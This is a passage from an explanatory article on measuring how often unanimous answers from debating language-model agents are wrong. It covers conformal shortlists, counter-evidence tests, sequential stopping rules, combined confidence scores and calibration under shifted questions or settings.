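All three agents would vote for A, but B also remains, so the system gives a person the question and a shortlist of A and B. If only A had remained, the system would have acted on it. If no option had reached 0.20, a person would have reviewed the question from the beginning.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 19 calibration questions, its right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are ranked. In 18 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold, which is the 18th calibration score. The shortlist therefore contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the agents' probabilities are badly calibrated, though poor probabilities make the shortlists longer. A 5% target for missing the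 right answer needs at least 19 calibration questions, with the largest score as the threshold, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

### What the shortlists caught

*From Debate to Decision* tested the method on 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions with a 5% error target. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and reached a wrong consensus on 469 of those, the 23.9% mentioned earlier. Counting the questions they had agreed on from the start, the agents finished with 586 wrong unanimous answers and 3,434 right ones.

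The method flagged an answer when it left more than one option on the shortlist. This flagged 81.9% of the wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the right ones. A person would have had to review about 1,575 of the 4,020 unanimous answers to find about 480 wrong ones. About 95.7% of the unflagged answers were right, compared with 85.4% of all unanimous answers.

The averages hide large differences between subjects:

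| Subject | Unanimous answers that were right | Wrong ones flagged | Right ones flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 94.7% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 90.8% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 88.7% | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 81.9% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Law | 68.0% | 97.5% | 95.9% |

In physics and chemistry, the flags separated right answers from wrong ones well. In law, the method flagged nearly everything, so a flag gave the reviewer almost no information. The average shortlist there had 6.9 of the ten options. In mathematics, the unanimous answers already came close to the 95% target, so the method could meet it while accepting most of the wrong ones.

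A stricter error target doesn't solve this, because debate can make agents very confident in wrong answers. When the right answer's probability falls close to zero on a few calibration questions, the threshold has to admit options with almost no probability. With a 1% error target, shortlists grew longer as the debate went on and often included nearly all ten options.

Simpler rules did about as well. Flagging every answer with an average probability below 0.95 caught 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers but also flagged 26.8% of the right ones. The useful information is therefore in the probabilities agents give to other options, which a vote count discards. The conformal method adds a shortlist for the reviewer and a guarantee about how often that list includes the right answer.

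That guarantee is an average over all questions. If 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard, a system could meet a 95% target by including the right answer on its shortlist for every easy question but only half the hard ones. When only one answer is left on the shortlist, that answer isn't guaranteed to be right 95% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round with a single remaining answer, because a wrong answer could be the only one left in any of several rounds. Running three agents for four rounds also takes 12 model calls per question.

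### Testing a unanimous answer against outside evidence

Wang and colleagues measured how often unanimous answers are wrong by looking only at questions on which all eight samples from Qwen3-8B agreed in the first round:

| Test | Questions with a unanimous first round | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
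| MedXpertQA (expert-level) | 29% | 79.0% |

They then looked for evidence against each unanimous answer on the first three tests. The model wrote search queries meant to contradict its answer, the system retrieved up to eight documents, and the model answered eight more times with those documents in its prompt. In the prompt, they described the challenge as coming from a devil's advocate, but instructed the model to change its answer only if the evidence warranted it. They counted a consensus as overturned if the new majority no longer supported it.

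The evidence overturned 14.0–26.5% of wrong consensus answers and 3.3–5.5% of right ones. To find out why, the researchers varied the documents and the instruction on the 746 unanimous MedQA questions:

| What the model saw before answering again | Wrong consensus overturned | Right consensus overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counter-evidence and a devil's-advocate instruction | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Counter-evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
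| Unrelated documents and a devil's-advocate instruction | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| A devil's-advocate instruction alone | 0% | 0% |

Telling a model to doubt itself did not, on its own, overturn any of the 746 answers, but evidence about the question had an effect under either instruction.

On MedQA, the test overturned 14 of the 100 unanimous answers that were wrong and about 27 of the 646 that were right. Although it overturned a larger share of the wrong answers, replacing every overturned answer would have done more harm than good. The test is better used to choose questions for a person to review. An answer that survives the test is not much more likely to be right, since about 12% of the surviving answers were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all the unanimous answers.

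Counting how many of the eight new answers matched the original choice gives a finer measure than checking whether the majority changed. Wang and colleagues combined this count with a check on whether the conclusions of the eight original explanations supported one another. On MedQA, the combined score was higher for a right consensus than for a wrong one 68.5% of the time.

They used this combined score to decide which unanimous answers the system could give without review. They tried a range of cut-offs on labelled questions and accepted one only if the answers above it contained so few errors that a true error rate above the target was very unlikely. The standard is strict because trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. For example, with 100 answers above a cut-off and a 15% target, their procedure allows at most four errors.

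With this 15% error target, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions on average, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The target is lenient, since only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong. Meeting a 10% target took 875 more labelled questions, and the system could then answer only 22% of the unanimous questions.

The search for counter-evidence took a median of 114 seconds per question, versus 72 seconds for producing the original answers. The three models tested, all with about 8 billion parameters, reacted differently, so the test needs recalibrating for each model. Llama-3.1-8B gave up as many as 28.3% of its right answers.

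### Deciding when to stop a debate

Labelled debates can also help decide whether another round is worth its cost. Morandi's stopping rule, mentioned earlier, adapts a sequential test by the statistician Abraham Wald, which examines evidence as it arrives and stops once there is enough. Let sᵣ be the judge model's agreement score after round r. Curves fitted to labelled debates show how likely each score is when a debate ends in a right answer (f₁) and when it ends in a wrong one (f₀). The rule adds up

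Λ = Σ log(f₁(sᵣ) / f₀(sᵣ))

The rule accepts the answer when Λ reaches log((1 − β)/α) and rejects the debate when Λ falls to log(β/(1 − α)). α is the tolerated chance of accepting a debate that should have been rejected, and β is the tolerated chance of rejecting one that should have been accepted. If both are 5%, the rule accepts an answer when the scores so far are at least 19 times as likely under f₁ as under f₀.

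Morandi's simulations used pairs of curves showing how likely each score is in debates that have converged and in debates that have not. With one pair, a score of 0.65 is about 4.5 times as likely after convergence as before it. One such score is not enough to end the debate, but a second raises the combined ratio to about 20 and ends it. A first score of 0.85 is about 110 times as likely after convergence, so it would end the debate at once.

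Multiplying the ratios treats the second score as independent evidence, although the agents have read one another's first answers. When Morandi simulated scores with a correlation of 0.6 between rounds, the error rates rose from under 2% to about 7%, above the 5% target. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes valid sequential tests for debating models as an open problem.

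The savings depend on what the rule replaces:

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | One blind vote | 99.0% | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K | Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.06 |
| MMLU | One blind vote | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 15 |
| MMLU | Wald's test | 94.2% | 32 |

The rule cut the number of calls by nearly three-quarters on GSM8K but more than doubled it on MMLU. A blind vote used the fewest calls on both tests, and chance could explain all the differences in accuracy. The most useful part of the method may be its calibration step. From the 40 labelled MMLU questions used to fit the curves, a user could have seen that the scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones, and abandoned the rule before running the longer debates.

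### Combining two agents' confidence

When two agents agree and each states its confidence, the user still needs a single confidence score for the shared answer. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, propose a way to calculate it. Each agent answers without seeing the other's response, then reads the other's reasoning and answers again, giving a confidence score each time. The method first corrects these scores using questions with known answers. It then keeps an agent's second answer only if the agent's confidence rose by more than a learned amount, and otherwise uses the first.

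If the two remaining answers agree, with confidences c₁ and c₂, the combined confidence is

c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

If two agents with confidences of 80% and 70% give the same answer, the method combines their confidences to 90%. If their answers differ, it chooses the more confident agent's answer and calculates a 63% chance that this answer is right, assuming that exactly one of the two is.

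Both figures are calculated as if the agents' evidence were independent. To correct for overlap, the method raises the combined odds to a power w, which is fitted to labelled questions. A w of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a smaller w means that the agents partly repeat each other. Elahi and colleagues fitted w in 120 settings, covering 30 pairs of open-weight models on five tests. It was below 1 in 118 of them, with a median of 0.65. At that value, the 90% in the example falls to 81%, so the second agent's agreement adds only one point to the first agent's 80%.

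The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.0 to 5.5 percentage points when confidence came from word probabilities, and from 11.2 to 6.3 when it came from the models' written estimates. It hardly changed which answers ranked as most reliable. That ranking depended on the earlier steps and was clearly worse when the researchers combined only the blind answers. A second answer can therefore add useful information if the blind one remains available.

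The method needs two sets of labelled questions, one to correct each agent's confidence and another to learn the remaining settings. It also improves the confidence score more reliably than it improves the answers. On MMLU, ordinary debate produced better answers than this method did.

### When the questions or the settings change

All of these methods depend on new questions resembling the calibration questions. If a hospital measured Qwen3-8B's consensus accuracy on MedQA and then used it on questions like those in MedXpertQA, it would expect about 13% of unanimous answers to be wrong, when the true figure could be 79%. The hospital might notice the change because unanimity drops from 59% to 29%. But unanimity was almost as common on MedMCQA (55%) as on MedQA, and the error rate there was two-thirds higher, so a steady agreement rate doesn't prove that agreed answers are still as reliable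 as before.

Calibration can also fail when it mixes different kinds of questions. Wang and colleagues could certify cut-offs for MedQA alone, but when they pooled it with the medical questions from MMLU-Pro, no cut-off met any of their error targets.

Calibration can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested conformal shortlists on eight small models, each working alone. It varied the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, and the numerical precision used to run the model. On MMLU-Pro with a 90% target, shortlists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the lowest was 50.8%.

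The worst failures came at low temperatures, which shift probability toward the model's most probable option. A correct answer ranked second can then fall below a threshold set at a higher temperature. Calibrating under every setting that might occur and using the most permissive threshold restores the guarantee for those settings, but it lengthens the shortlists and gives reviewers more work. A debate has many more settings that could matter, including the models, the prompts and the number of rounds, so changing any of them calls for recalibration.

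### Without labelled answers

Without knowing the correct answers, users can detect some errors that models share, but they can't measure how often agreed answers are correct. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of contradictory statements, one true and one false, such as "the bridge opened before 1900" and "the bridge did not open before 1900". If two models both accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is false. In three sets of claims, this method showed that at least 2–11% of what two models both accepted was false. The true figure was higher, at 8–37%, because the method misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

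Other methods estimate error rates from patterns of agreement. The best known, named after the statisticians Dawid and Skene, assumes that models err independently once the right answer is fixed. Gorbett and colleagues found that it usually underestimated shared errors on one of their sets, as one would expect when errors are correlated. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also uses agreement in place of labels. Its method was the best of those compared at choosing which answers to keep, but you can't tell from a good ranking how many of the kept answers are wrong.

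A user without labels can create them by having a person check a random sample of the answers the models agreed on. Checking only disputed answers would never reveal a wrong consensus. If the person finds no mistakes in a sample of 50 agreed answers, the error rate among all such answers is probably below 6%, as long as the questions and the system stay the same.
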